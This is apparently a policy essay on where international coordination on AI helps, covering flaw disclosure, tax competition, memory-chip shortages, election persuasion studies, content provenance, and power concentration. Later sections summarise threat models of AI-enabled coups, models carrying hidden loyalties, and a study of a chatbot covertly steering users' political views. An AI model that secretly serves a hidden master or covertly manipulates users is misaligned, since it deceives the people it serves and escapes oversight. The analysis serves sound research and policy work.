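National resilience deserves most of the money. Offline backups, separate networks and recovery drills are effective against any attacker, including one using a model that no treaty covers. A country that pays for them gets most of the benefit itself. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a set of proposals for American infrastructure, argues that building in such protection now is much cheaper than adding it after power and water companies have come to depend on AI.

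A country cannot fix flaws in a foreign company's software by protecting its own networks. It needs researchers everywhere to report flaws to the software's makers, and the makers to send patches to every customer. Much of this already happens without governments, which is fortunate because governments have mixed motives. Their spy agencies and armed forces use unpatched flaws to break into other countries' computers, and a flaw stops being useful to them once the software's maker fixes it.

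The US National Security Agency kept one such flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years. Someone stole the agency's exploit and published it, and in May 2017 attackers used it in WannaCry, a program that locked computers in about 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals. Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier, so the victims suffered from their own delay in patching as well as the agency's secrecy.

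States also hesitate to tell each other about flaws because the recipient might use them. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required makers of network products to report flaws to the government within two days, usually well before a patch is ready. A foreign company that warns a Chinese partner may therefore be warning Chinese intelligence too. Rivals can more safely share patches, signs that an attack is under way, and news of accidents. The United States and China announced a channel for news of accidents in September 2026. A promise to disclose every flaw would be nearly impossible to verify, since outsiders can't check which flaws a spy agency knows about.

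AI may make it less attractive for governments to keep software flaws secret. Suppose a rival has a 1% chance each month of finding a flaw that an agency is keeping secret. Over a year, the chance is about 11%. If better models raise the monthly chance to 10%, the yearly chance rises to 72%, and the agency is probably leaving its own country open to attack through a flaw that a rival will soon be able to use too. A government would then gain by telling the software's maker at once, whether or not other governments did the same.

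## Does economic disruption call for coordination?

Governments can provide most of what displaced workers need without help from abroad. The case for joint action is strongest for tax, because if one country alone raises its tax on AI profits, the profits may just move to other countries. AI can also take service exports from poorer countries, concentrate profits in a few rich ones and cause shortages of parts that everyone uses. These effects cross borders too, but a treaty would do less to address them.

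### What a government can do alone

Unemployment benefits, retraining and wage subsidies mostly help people in the country that pays for them. A country that retrains a translator as a nurse gains a nurse, whatever its neighbours do. Evaluations of past retraining programmes have often found modest effects. Nobody knows which occupations will be safe from AI in ten years, so governments have to guess which jobs to retrain people for, but they can pay unemployment benefits without making that guess.

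Poorer governments have the same freedom to act but fewer means. In low-income and lower-middle-income countries, almost 90% of workers are in businesses with fewer than ten people, and more than half are self-employed, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*. An unemployment benefit that depends on payroll contributions would hardly reach these workers. Such a government lacks money and administrative capacity, but if it had them, it could use both without any other country changing its policies.

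### How large the effects are so far

The Delphi panel considered inequality and unemployment a serious risk even with mitigations, but by late 2026 AI had changed whole economies very little. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) used the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy to estimate the effects of the data-centre boom. Spending on data centres and their equipment had reached about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. Yet the boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, mainly because most of the equipment comes from abroad and imports don't add to GDP. Together with the accompanying rise in share prices, it had raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points.

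These figures measure the effect of building data centres, not of using AI. Furman calls the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large" and leaves them out of the estimate. The model may also understate the effects. Furman warns in *What If?* that it tends to show small responses, partly because its assumptions come from calmer times.

Federal Reserve staff reached a similar view of the labour market. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI's effects on jobs are small and somewhat mixed, and that the recent rise in productivity growth seems mostly to predate generative AI. Economists disagree about whether AI has raised productivity at all. In interviews reported in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026), Furman thought AI might have added about half a percentage point to American productivity in total since 2019, while Ilian Mihov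 of INSEAD business school saw no such gain. Mihov also thought technology companies were blaming AI for layoffs that really resulted from hiring too many people during the pandemic.

Weak effects now don't rule out large ones later, since firms often need years to reorganise their work around a new technology. The forecasts that the United Nations panel collected vary widely. In the most cautious, AI adds less than 1% to productivity over ten years. In a scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold, but wages fall sharply and workers' share of national income drops from around 60% towards zero. In a survey, economists and other forecasters disagreed mostly about how economies would absorb AI, not about how fast it would improve.

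The International Labour Organization (ILO) estimated in 2025 that about a quarter of the world's workers were in occupations exposed to generative AI. The share ranged from 34% in rich countries to 11% in the poorest. Exposure means AI could do or assist with some of the tasks, so the estimate is not a forecast of job losses. A study described by the World Bank examined online job postings in 84 economies from 2021 to 2025. It found that after ChatGPT's release, postings for jobs that AI could easily replace fell substantially in rich countries, but the fall elsewhere was small and could have been due to chance. Online postings are a poor guide to hiring in countries where most people find work in other ways.

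Poorer countries may be losing fewer jobs to AI because they use it less, but using it less also means missing some of the gains. By April 2025, nearly 25% of internet users in rich countries had adopted ChatGPT, compared with 0.7% in low-income countries.

### Lost service exports

AI can already do part of the work of call centres and back offices, which have let some countries sell services to richer ones without first building large factories. In the Philippines, this industry employed about 1.8 million people in 2024 and earned roughly 8% of national income.

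According to the World Bank, generative AI has reduced monthly job listings in South Asia by about 20% in the white-collar occupations that are most exposed to it and easiest to replace. Listings across all firms fell by only about 1.6%, but they fell more at subsidiaries of foreign multinationals, which can easily move automated work back to their home countries. Few people work in such occupations, but these jobs contribute heavily to growth. In Kenya, finance, professional services and information technology provided 2% of jobs but 19% of growth between 2006 and 2019.

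Studies disagree about how AI affects offshoring. Some find that it leads companies to buy more services from abroad, because foreign workers become more productive. Others find no effect, or losses on online freelance platforms. Better machine translation could also help an accountant in Vietnam sell to clients in Germany. It is too early to say whether poorer countries will export fewer services overall.

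Suppose a French insurer pays a Moroccan call centre 10 million a year and replaces it with an AI system that costs 3 million. France gains 7 million. If the Moroccan workers find other work worth 5 million, Morocco loses 5 million, so the two countries together are 2 million better off. A treaty that banned the switch would prevent that gain. France could pay Morocco 5 million in compensation and still be 2 million better off, but it has no selfish reason to do so.

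This example shows the difference between two arguments for cooperation that people often confuse. The efficiency argument is that countries can all do better by acting jointly than separately. A call for France to compensate Morocco relies instead on the justice argument, that those who gain from AI owe something to those who lose, even without getting anything in return.

If the workers stay unemployed, however, Morocco loses the full 10 million, and the two countries together are 3 million worse off. This is a serious possibility in parts of the Middle East and North Africa, where youth unemployment exceeds 25 to 30% in some countries and is concentrated among educated people. Even so, paying for new jobs would be better than forcing a company to keep the old ones.

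In *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (2021), Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz worried that AI could reverse the gains that developing countries have made from joining the world economy. AI reduces the need for labour, which these countries have in abundance, and may reduce the need for some of the raw materials they export, while winner-takes-all markets favour the countries where the leading companies are based. A government can tax winners and compensate losers within its own country, but no government has the authority to tax winners in other countries when its whole country loses. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore wanted changes to international rules on tax, competition and intellectual property, and efforts to steer innovation towards technology that makes workers more useful.

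They wrote before generative AI, which has so far threatened office work in rich countries more than manual work in poor ones. But robots could revive their argument. The World Bank projects that 25% of employment in low- and middle-income countries will be exposed to AI by 2035 if progress is moderate, and more than half if AI can also do routine manual work.

### Profits gathering in a few countries

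*The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025) uses a model of the world economy to estimate that AI could raise growth more than twice as much in advanced economies as in low-income ones. Better preparation would narrow the gap but probably not close it. *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia* (Che, Xin and Yoshida, 2026) adds that emerging economies may at first grow more slowly because AI raises the cost of capital. A Thai factory, for example, may pay more for a loan because data centres elsewhere are competing for the money.

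Rich countries can grow faster without poor countries falling further behind. The World Bank cites projections that, without AI, advanced economies would grow by 1.2% a year in the 2020s and developing ones by 4.1%, a difference of 2.9 percentage points. In the most optimistic AI scenario, the rates are 3.6% and 4.9%, so the difference shrinks to 1.3 points. Developing countries would still be catching up, but at less than half the speed. Growth rates also vary widely among developing countries, and the poorest may not be catching up at all.

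Within poorer countries, a small group benefits most from AI. *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (Fan and Nguyen, 2026) analyzed five rounds of data on how people use Anthropic's models and found that a few professionals generated virtually all the value in developing economies. The data cover only Anthropic's customers, so they probably miss many people who use free chatbots on their phones. The UN Development Programme's *The Next Great Divergence* reports that nearly 70% of the world's 1.2 billion AI users live in developing countries, though usage is still close to 5% in many of the poorest.

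Some of America's data-centre spending already goes to other countries through trade. The increase over the earlier trend includes imported equipment worth about 1% of GDP, or more than $300 billion a year at Furman's figures. Low- and middle-income countries supply about a third of the world's exports of goods used for AI, led by China, Mexico, Malaysia, Vietnam and Thailand. Few of the poorest countries make anything that data centres need, and those that do would suffer if the boom ended.

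Customers may also gain more from AI than its makers do. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in the United States kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations in the second half of the twentieth century. Customers may get a smaller share of the value of AI than they did of those innovations, because a few companies dominate chips, cloud services and the most advanced models, and can charge higher prices.

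High prices from weak competition are inefficient, so in principle governments could all gain by acting together against them. But the country where a dominant company is based also profits from what foreigners overpay, which gives it a reason to refuse. Buyers could act without that country. Poorer countries already buy vaccines jointly to get better prices, and a group of them could negotiate for AI services the same way. Open-weight models would strengthen the group's position, since it could run one of those instead.

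### Profits that escape tax

Two countries each have AI companies that make a profit of 50, for a total of 100. If both tax profits at 25%, each collects 12.5. If one cuts its rate to 15% and attracts all the profit, it collects 15 and the other gets nothing. The other country then has a reason to cut its rate to 15% too, after which each collects 7.5, which is 5 less than if neither had cut its rate.

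This depends on how much of the profit can move. The country that cuts its rate loses 5 in tax on the profit it already has, so it gains only if it attracts more than 33 of the other country's 50. Tax havens are usually small because a very small country has much less tax to lose. If it starts with a profit of 1, it loses 0.1, which it recovers by attracting less than 1 more.

AI companies can move profits between countries fairly easily. A data centre stays where it is, but a company can assign the rights to its models and chip designs to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and have its other subsidiaries pay for using them. Countries have competed for such profits for decades. Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman calculated that the average corporate tax rate fell from 49% in 1985 to 24% in 2018, and that multinationals were moving more than a third of their foreign profits to tax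 havens. Ireland spent years in court arguing that Apple did not owe it €13 billion in back taxes, and lost in 2024.

In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15% for companies with annual revenue of at least €750 million. Suppose a company books a profit of 100 in a country that taxes it at 5%. That country collects 5, and the country where the company has its headquarters can collect the missing 10. The low-tax country therefore gains little by undercutting others, and might as well charge 15% itself. This makes the agreement largely self-enforcing in Barrett's sense. Dozens of countries have put it into law, and the OECD estimated in 2024 that it would raise an extra $155 billion to $192 billion a year.

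A 15% tax floor would not have stopped each country's revenue from falling from 12.5 to 7.5. But without the floor, the two countries could keep undercutting each other until they collected almost nothing.

The United States never adopted the agreement. In 2025 the Trump administration rejected it, and Congress considered a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that applied it to American companies. In January 2026 the participating countries exempted companies with American parents from the main top-up rules, on the grounds that the United States has its own minimum tax on foreign profits. That tax pools profits from different countries, so a company can offset a low rate in one country against a high rate in another. Countries can still charge American companies the minimum on profits declared within their own borders, but the exemption weakens the agreement most for American companies,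 which are likely to make the largest AI profits.

A companion proposal would have let countries tax part of the largest multinationals' profits based on where the companies' customers live. This would have mattered more to countries that use AI but don't build it. Negotiators published a draft treaty in 2023, but it has not taken effect. Some countries tax the revenue of foreign technology companies on their own, though Canada dropped its tax in June 2025 under American pressure. A less contentious option is to charge ordinary sales tax on AI subscriptions, which needs no treaty, but customers would probably pay most of it.

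Better tax cooperation would be worthwhile even if AI disappointed, and it becomes much more valuable if AI shifts income from wages to profits. Rich countries collect around half of their revenue from taxes on work. If wages shrank and profits could move freely, governments would have less money just as more people needed benefits. The United Nations panel lists this as a question for further study. Governments can preserve the minimum tax without waiting for the answer, and their priority should be closing the gap between it and the American system.

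### The memory-chip shortage

Phones and data centres need memory chips, and three companies (Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron) make most of one essential kind. AI orders and long-term supply agreements now take up about half of the available capacity, according to a December forecast by the market researcher IDC, reported in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026). Phone makers have to pay more for the rest. Worldwide smartphone shipments fell by a record 22% in the third quarter, according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026).

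Cheap phones are affected most because memory makes up more of their cost. The forecast is for shipments of phones under $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027. The previous forecast for 2027 was 285 million, according to GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026), so the figure could easily change again. Part of the drop comes from phones rising above $200 in price. The whole market is forecast to shrink by about 314 million phones over the same period, less than the fall of 353 million in cheap ones, so sales above $200 would rise slightly. Still, someone who could afford a phone at $150 may not be able to afford the same one at $220, and in many poor countries a phone is also a bank account and the only way to use the internet.

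Memory makers will probably respond to high prices by building more capacity, but this takes years and the new supply will probably go to AI first. Gangwar reports that IDC expects relief only in the second half of 2028. A treaty to divide chips between phones and data centres would hardly be faster, because negotiators would have to agree on how many phones the world needs, and the shortage might end before they did. Governments can help buyers sooner by cutting their own taxes on cheap phones, as South Africa did in 2025.

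An agreement could stop governments from making a shortage worse. When rice prices rose in 2007 and 2008, several exporters restricted sales to protect their own consumers, which pushed prices up further for everyone else. Will Martin and Kym Anderson attributed about 45% of the rise in the world price to governments trying to shield their own markets. In 2011 the G20 set up a system to share information about food stocks and discourage panic. A similar system for chips would be cheap, and exporters and importers would both have reason to join.

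Coordination on chips is harder in one respect, because some governments restrict them to hold back a rival. Aaronson (2025) argues in *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies* that export controls, subsidies and rules favouring local suppliers can benefit one country at the expense of others, and may break trade rules. Those trade rules have a national security exception, which the United States is unlikely to give up for the most advanced AI chips. It would concede much less by promising not to restrict ordinary memory chips in an emergency.

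### Sharing AI income and computing power

Some proposals would share the proceeds of AI directly. Under a "windfall clause", which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, AI companies would promise to give away a growing share of any profits above a very high threshold, such as 1% of the world's output. That is now more than $1 trillion a year, several times what any company has ever earned. A company therefore gives up almost nothing by making the promise today, and may agree to it while it still doubts that it will ever earn so much. But a company that did earn that much would have strong reasons to look for a way out of the promise and the resources to find one.

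Other proposals involve sharing computing power. In February 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a $3 billion fund to give developing countries skills, data and affordable computing. American data-centre spending reaches that amount in less than two days. Such a fund could help a university in Nairobi that has researchers but can't afford the hardware.

Access to AI would help less in places that lack reliable electricity and basic schooling. In sub-Saharan Africa, according to the World Bank, nearly a third of rural schools have no reliable electricity and almost nine in ten 10-year-olds can't read a simple text. Even where people have access, it doesn't always help. When small businesses in Kenya received an AI adviser, those that were already doing well improved, but weaker ones did worse, partly because their owners more often followed generic advice that didn't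 suit them. Most poor countries should probably fund electricity, schooling and help with adapting existing models before a national computing centre.

The case for these transfers rests mainly on justice. AI companies trained their models on the writing and images of people around the world, mostly without paying them, and someone who loses a call-centre job in Manila to AI has done nothing to deserve it. There is also an efficiency case, since rich countries gain when poorer ones can detect outbreaks or secure their computers, and perhaps when fewer people feel forced to emigrate. Those gains would justify some of the transfers advocates want, but not sharing AI income in general.

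The obvious objection to sharing AI tax revenue with other countries is that voters won't support it. Most rich countries have never met the UN target, set in 1970, of giving 0.7% of national income in aid. Aid fell in 2024, and the United States closed its main aid agency in 2025. If AI does cause large job losses, displaced workers at home will have the first claim on revenue from any new tax. A government that resists even letting other countries tax its companies is very unlikely to send them a share of that revenue.

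This objection is about feasibility rather than fairness, and it is weaker against aid with a specific purpose. Since 2003 the United States has spent more than $100 billion fighting HIV abroad, with bipartisan support for most of that time. Aid for rural electricity or disease surveillance is more likely to win political support than a general claim on AI profits. Poorer countries would be unwise to count on either, and stand to gain more in the near term from the right to tax AI sales in their own markets.

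## Do political manipulation and the concentration of power call for coordination?

Each country's own laws are the main defence against both problems. Cooperation can help more with manipulation, since almost every government would gain from a shared way of marking where images and recordings come from. Concentrated power is more dangerous, but it is harder to cooperate on because the rulers most likely to abuse AI would have to agree to restrain themselves.

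### Cheaper persuasion and impersonation

Anyone who wants to manipulate voters in secret has to write messages, invent believable people to send them, and get voters to pay attention. AI makes the first two much cheaper. At £30 an hour, a skilled debater costs £7 for a 14-minute online conversation with one voter. A language model can write the debater's side for pennies, in any major language, while holding thousands of other conversations at the same time. Software can also copy a politician's voice from a short recording.

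Foreign governments already use these tools. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and had tried to place almost 100 false stories in news outlets around the world (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). Some legitimate outlets published them.

AI helps less with getting people's attention. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* argues that voters already receive so many messages during an election that AI-generated ones add little. Companies that run popular chatbots are an exception, because they already have a huge audience. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball. Users noticed at once, but a company could slant its chatbot's answers much more subtly.

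### Persuasion in experiments

In paid experiments, talking to a chatbot changes political opinions quite a lot. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. The most persuasive version of GPT-4o moved people's agreement by almost 12 points on a 100-point scale. In one of the experiments, about 40% of the effect remained a month later.

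Giving the models personal information added less than half a point to their persuasive effect, although many people fear that AI will tailor its arguments to each voter. Telling them to use plenty of facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction. The researchers also had a second model choose the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies, which raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9. That is roughly level with an earlier version of GPT-4o, so groups with little money can have persuasive AI too. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. According to the United Nations panel, false claims persuaded people just as well as true ones.

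AI can also persuade people better than experts can. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), 56 elite debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and AI moved them by 4.6 points more, although the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and began almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Its advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can supply.

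AI may be more useful for mobilising supporters than for converting opponents. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions. A conversation with AI raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, mostly among people who already supported the cause. The arguments that changed the most opinions were not the ones that produced the most signatures.

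Votes for well-known candidates are harder to change. Scientific American describes an experiment in which a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump moved Americans by a couple of points, though the effects were larger in Canada and Poland. Nature Asia (2025) points out that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear how well the results apply to real campaigns.

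*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion in conditions closer to everyday use, with 3,160 registered American voters using a chatbot built for the study. For eight weeks, some participants' chatbot looked for natural openings to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. This moved their views by 0.034 standard deviations, while one openly persuasive conversation moved other participants' views by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote, the secret campaign would have shifted support by about 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance, while the open conversation would have shifted it by 21.

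The chatbot had few openings to bring up basic income. It did so in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to influence never saw a mention, even after the researchers added features that steered users towards economics. Participants also rated this chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it. A company could push harder, but more users would notice, and outside auditors could detect the change by regularly asking the chatbot the same questions.

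The experiment is better evidence about quiet manipulation than paid debates are, although it covered only one issue and its instructions were deliberately restrained. Even a small effect could decide a close election. If 30% of voters used a biased chatbot and 1 in 100 of them switched candidates because of it, the gap between two candidates would change by 0.6 points, which is more than the roughly 0.2 points by which Joe Biden won Georgia in 2020.

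### What happened in real elections

Researchers have found little sign that AI changed election results. The Alan Turing Institute found almost no evidence that AI affected the 2024 European elections, according to Vice's *Did AI Deepfakes Change the 2024 US Election*. Campaigns used far more AI in the November 2026 American midterms. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) reports a count of 220 AI-generated adverts worth more than $137 million, up from $50,000 in the 2024 cycle.

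These adverts did not sway voters, according to *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026). James Talarico won the Senate race in Texas despite being one of the candidates whom opponents most often imitated in deepfakes. This is weak evidence, because he might have won by more without them. Many voters said a fake had fooled them in a poll reported in *43% of voters say they’ve been fooled by AI ads this campaign* (Rafferty, 2026). But a voter can believe a fake video without changing their vote, and voters who never learned they had been fooled would have answered no.

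*What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that only 8% of American adults said they had asked chatbots about the election. It also describes tests in which chatbots' answers about when, where and how to vote were mostly 92 to 95% accurate, but less accurate in Spanish. For now, mistakes about where to vote may be a bigger problem than bias about candidates.

The most serious disputed case was in Romania, where the Constitutional Court annulled a presidential election in December 2024 because of digital interference, the first such decision in European history. The United Nations panel notes that test accounts were reportedly shown several times more content supporting one candidate than a rival, though the platform disputed this. Recommendation algorithms and coordinated accounts seem to have mattered more than AI-generated material, but experts still disagree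 about the role of AI.

Politicians can also dismiss genuine recordings as fakes, which researchers call the liar's dividend. *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) reported that experts worry about this as well as about voters believing fakes. Experiments that measure the effect of a single conversation or advert would miss any slow loss of trust that results.

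### How content provenance works

The main standard for content provenance, or showing where an image or recording came from, is C2PA, developed by a coalition that includes Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. It works as follows:

1. When someone takes a photograph or generates an image, the camera or program computes a fingerprint, a short code that would change if anyone altered the image. It puts the fingerprint in a record with details such as the time and whether AI made the image, then signs the record with a secret digital key.
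2. The record travels inside the file. If someone crops the image in a compatible program, the program adds this to the record and signs it again.
3. A platform or browser computes the fingerprint again and compares it with the record. It also checks that the signature came from a trusted key. If everything matches, it can show users a label.

The record is easily lost. A screenshot does not copy it, and many platforms strip out such metadata when they compress an upload. In October 2025 The Washington Post tested eight platforms by uploading an AI-generated video that carried a record, and only YouTube told viewers that the video was artificial. Hidden watermarks in the image survive better, but people can damage them. Some makers of image generators don't take part, and anyone who runs an open-weight generator can switch the marking off. A signature can also be wrong. Nikon revoked the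 certificates for one of its cameras in 2025 after a user got it to sign an image it hadn't taken.

If 100 of 1,000 images are AI-generated and 60 of those carry a mark, 40 of the 940 unmarked images are still AI-generated. The chance that an unmarked image is fake falls from 10% to about 4%, but someone who assumes that every unmarked image is real may be easier to fool. Asking a chatbot is not a good alternative, since most of those that Ahmed and colleagues tested could not recognise AI-generated media, even their own.

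Provenance is therefore more useful for proving that something is genuine than for detecting fakes. If a news agency signs its footage of a politician taking a bribe, the politician will find it harder to call the footage AI-generated. But a signature can't show that a scene wasn't staged or that a caption is accurate.

### A shared standard and separate speech laws

Even rival states would gain from a shared standard for marking AI-generated content, because each could read the other's marks. China has required labels on such content since September 2025, including hidden ones inside the file, and the EU's AI Act requires machine-readable marks. If the two systems are incompatible, a European platform may miss a Chinese-made fake of a German minister, and a Chinese platform may miss a European-made fake of a Chinese official. Neither side has to trust the other to benefit, which helps explain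 why provenance scored well in the study by Dennis and colleagues. A state could leave its own propaganda unmarked, but other countries would be no worse off than without the standard. The standard should let photographers stay anonymous, because otherwise it would help police find whoever filmed a protest.

Governments don't agree on which speech is harmful. Germany punishes Holocaust denial, the American constitution protects it, and China punishes much criticism of the Communist Party. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires its members to ban propaganda for war, but the United States joined with a reservation to protect free speech. A global treaty against "disinformation" would probably either be too vague to have much effect or help governments justify censorship.

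States could instead promise not to pose secretly as another country's citizens, which would restrict conduct rather than content. But covert campaigns of this kind are hard to trace, and democracies run them too. Reuters revealed in 2024 that the US military had used fake accounts during the pandemic to discredit China's vaccine in the Philippines.

Domestic law works well against culprits inside the country. When robocalls in a copy of Biden's voice told people not to vote in a 2024 primary, American regulators fined the consultant responsible $6 million. They could hardly have enforced a fine against an operative in Tehran. Friendly governments can help each other counter foreign campaigns by sharing evidence, since operatives often reuse the same accounts and methods in several countries. Sharing evidence is worthwhile even if the governments behind the campaigns never agree to stop.

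### Why rulers need other people

No ruler can govern alone. Officials must carry out orders, soldiers and police must enforce them, and workers must produce the wealth the state taxes. Any of these groups can refuse. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, many soldiers and police officers followed their orders half-heartedly, and parliament voted to end martial law within hours. The Constitutional Court later credited the quick vote to the citizens who resisted and to the passive conduct of the soldiers and police.

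*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) explains how AI could weaken a check on government power. If a government treats its security forces, or the people they come from, too badly, those forces may overthrow it or let others do so. It would have less to fear if AI carried out the surveillance and operated the weapons. The government might also use AI to predict protests and stop them before they grew.

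### AI-enabled coups

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described how a few people could use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey no one else. Someone could train systems that appear to serve the public but secretly serve that person. Or a small group could keep for itself an AI far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) notes that a few compromised systems would be enough, because a whole AI workforce could be derived from them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a hypothetical company executive and a few trusted researchers who begin using their unrestricted access to the company's next model to gain power.

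Suppose a coup needs ten commanders, and each is 80% likely to obey, independently of the others. The chance that all ten obey is about 11%. If AI that always obeys replaces eight of them, the chance rises to 64%. Real commanders watch each other, so even without AI, all ten may obey or all may refuse, depending on whether the plotter looks likely to win.

Armies and ministries still depend on people, and current AI can't occupy a parliament, so a coup carried out mostly by AI is unlikely in the next few years. But governments will decide whom their military AI obeys well before that changes. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) observes that democracies now erode more often through elected leaders expanding their own powers than through classic coups. Such a leader could use AI to replace civil servants who object.

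Plotters may also face opponents with equally good AI. Governments have long divided armed force among separate bodies to make coups harder, and they could do the same with computing, as long as no single group could disable all the backups. They could also buy AI from several suppliers, have independent experts check it for hidden loyalties, and build military AI to refuse clearly illegal orders. Soldiers are already supposed to refuse such orders, though generals may dislike weapons that can. A country gets most of the benefit of these safeguards itself, so it has no reason to wait for a treaty.

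### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose power without anyone plotting to take it. In the scenario Kulveit and colleagues call gradual disempowerment, companies replace workers and governments replace officials because AI does the work better or more cheaply. As the economy and the state depend less on people, people have less influence over them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, describes a related danger that teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone, even if the teams' work reflects human values less well.

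A government that keeps people in important jobs for the sake of democracy, rather than replacing them with AI, may fall behind one that doesn't. This competition makes it hard for one country to act alone, which is a reason to coordinate. But it is a weak basis for a treaty at present, because nobody knows how to measure people's loss of influence or what limit would prevent it.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The rapid progress of 2026 makes that assumption easier to defend, though voters or courts could still stop governments from using what companies build. Another objection is that good institutions may survive if countries build them early. Governments funded by oil depend less on taxpayers, and many are autocratic, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and stayed one. However, Norway still needed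 its soldiers and civil servants, and AI might replace them too.

### Surveillance exports, foreign support and foreign AI

Some of the tools that concentrate power come from abroad. Steven Feldstein counted 63 countries using AI surveillance technology from Chinese companies in 2019, and 32 using American technology. The tools seem to work. Martin Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese local governments bought more facial recognition after unrest, and that protests then declined. They also found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to import the technology from China when they faced unrest themselves.

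If one country stops selling surveillance systems, the buyer can go to another. A ban would therefore work only if every major supplier joined, and China has little reason to do so. Democracies can still refuse to supply tools for repression, and together they could withhold chips or software that are hard to replace, but this would probably not stop a determined government.

Foreign support can also replace the people a ruler needs. When staff at Belarusian state television went on strike in 2020 over a rigged election, Russians came to do their jobs. A powerful ally could one day provide AI systems to do the work of officials or police, much more cheaply than it could send people.

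Most countries depend on AI they cannot build or inspect. The United Nations panel cites a study of 37 countries. Language models rated the countries with tighter media control more favourably, perhaps because the models were trained on text from a controlled press. One state's censorship may therefore influence chatbots' answers in other countries. It would be far worse if a foreign model running a tax office or an army had a hidden loyalty. Smaller countries could share the cost of testing such models, since each would otherwise repeat much the same work.

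### Would the governments that need restraint accept it?

The UN secretary-general told the Security Council in November that power in the hands of a few countries and companies cannot go unaccountable (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). But a ruler who wants to use AI to watch opponents has no reason to sign a treaty against it, or to obey one after signing. Governments don't want the same outcome on concentrated power, so it fails the first question in the test for coordination.

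Oona Hathaway found in 2002 that countries that joined human rights treaties often behaved no better than similar countries that didn't. Beth Simmons later found improvements in countries moving towards democracy, where citizens could use the treaties in court and in campaigns. The Council of Europe's convention on AI will probably also help most in such countries, but it would do little in a country whose courts obey the ruler.

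Governments sometimes accept scrutiny they dislike. Many invite foreign election observers, for example, because refusing would look like an admission of cheating. Susan Hyde studied Armenia's 2003 presidential election, in which observers visited a nearly random selection of polling stations. In the first round, the incumbent's vote share was about 6 percentage points lower at the stations they visited, which suggests that their presence reduced fraud. But governments have learned to invite friendly observers as well, or to cheat where nobody is watching.

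Outside experts could inspect a government's AI in a similar way, and aid donors or the European Union could require inspection as a condition of aid or membership. Software is harder to observe than a ballot box, since officials could show inspectors one model and run another. Such pressure also works only on governments that need something from the others. No donor can make the United States or China act, although they could do the most good by requiring their companies' models to refuse to help anyone, including the two countries' own leaders, seize power illegally.

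## Does military use of AI call for agreements between states?

A state can decide how carefully its own officers check a missile warning but not how carefully its rival's do, and a mistake by either could start a war that kills people in both countries. Agreements are therefore most useful for nuclear weapons and crisis communication. They are harder to reach on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, because the states that expect to gain most from these weapons can refuse to join.

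### How AI could make war more likely

If governments try to keep up with rivals by using AI to automate part of their military response, officers may have less time to check whether a warning is false. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged this a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved far more missiles. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had set off the warning.

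Suppose two rivals each get one serious false alarm a decade, and that a careful check catches 99% of them while a hurried check catches 90%. Over 50 years, the chance that at least one false alarm gets through is about 10% if both states are careful, 44% if only one hurries, and 65% if both hurry. A state that checks carefully therefore lowers the risk for both countries, but it is still exposed to the false alarms its rival fails to catch by hurrying.

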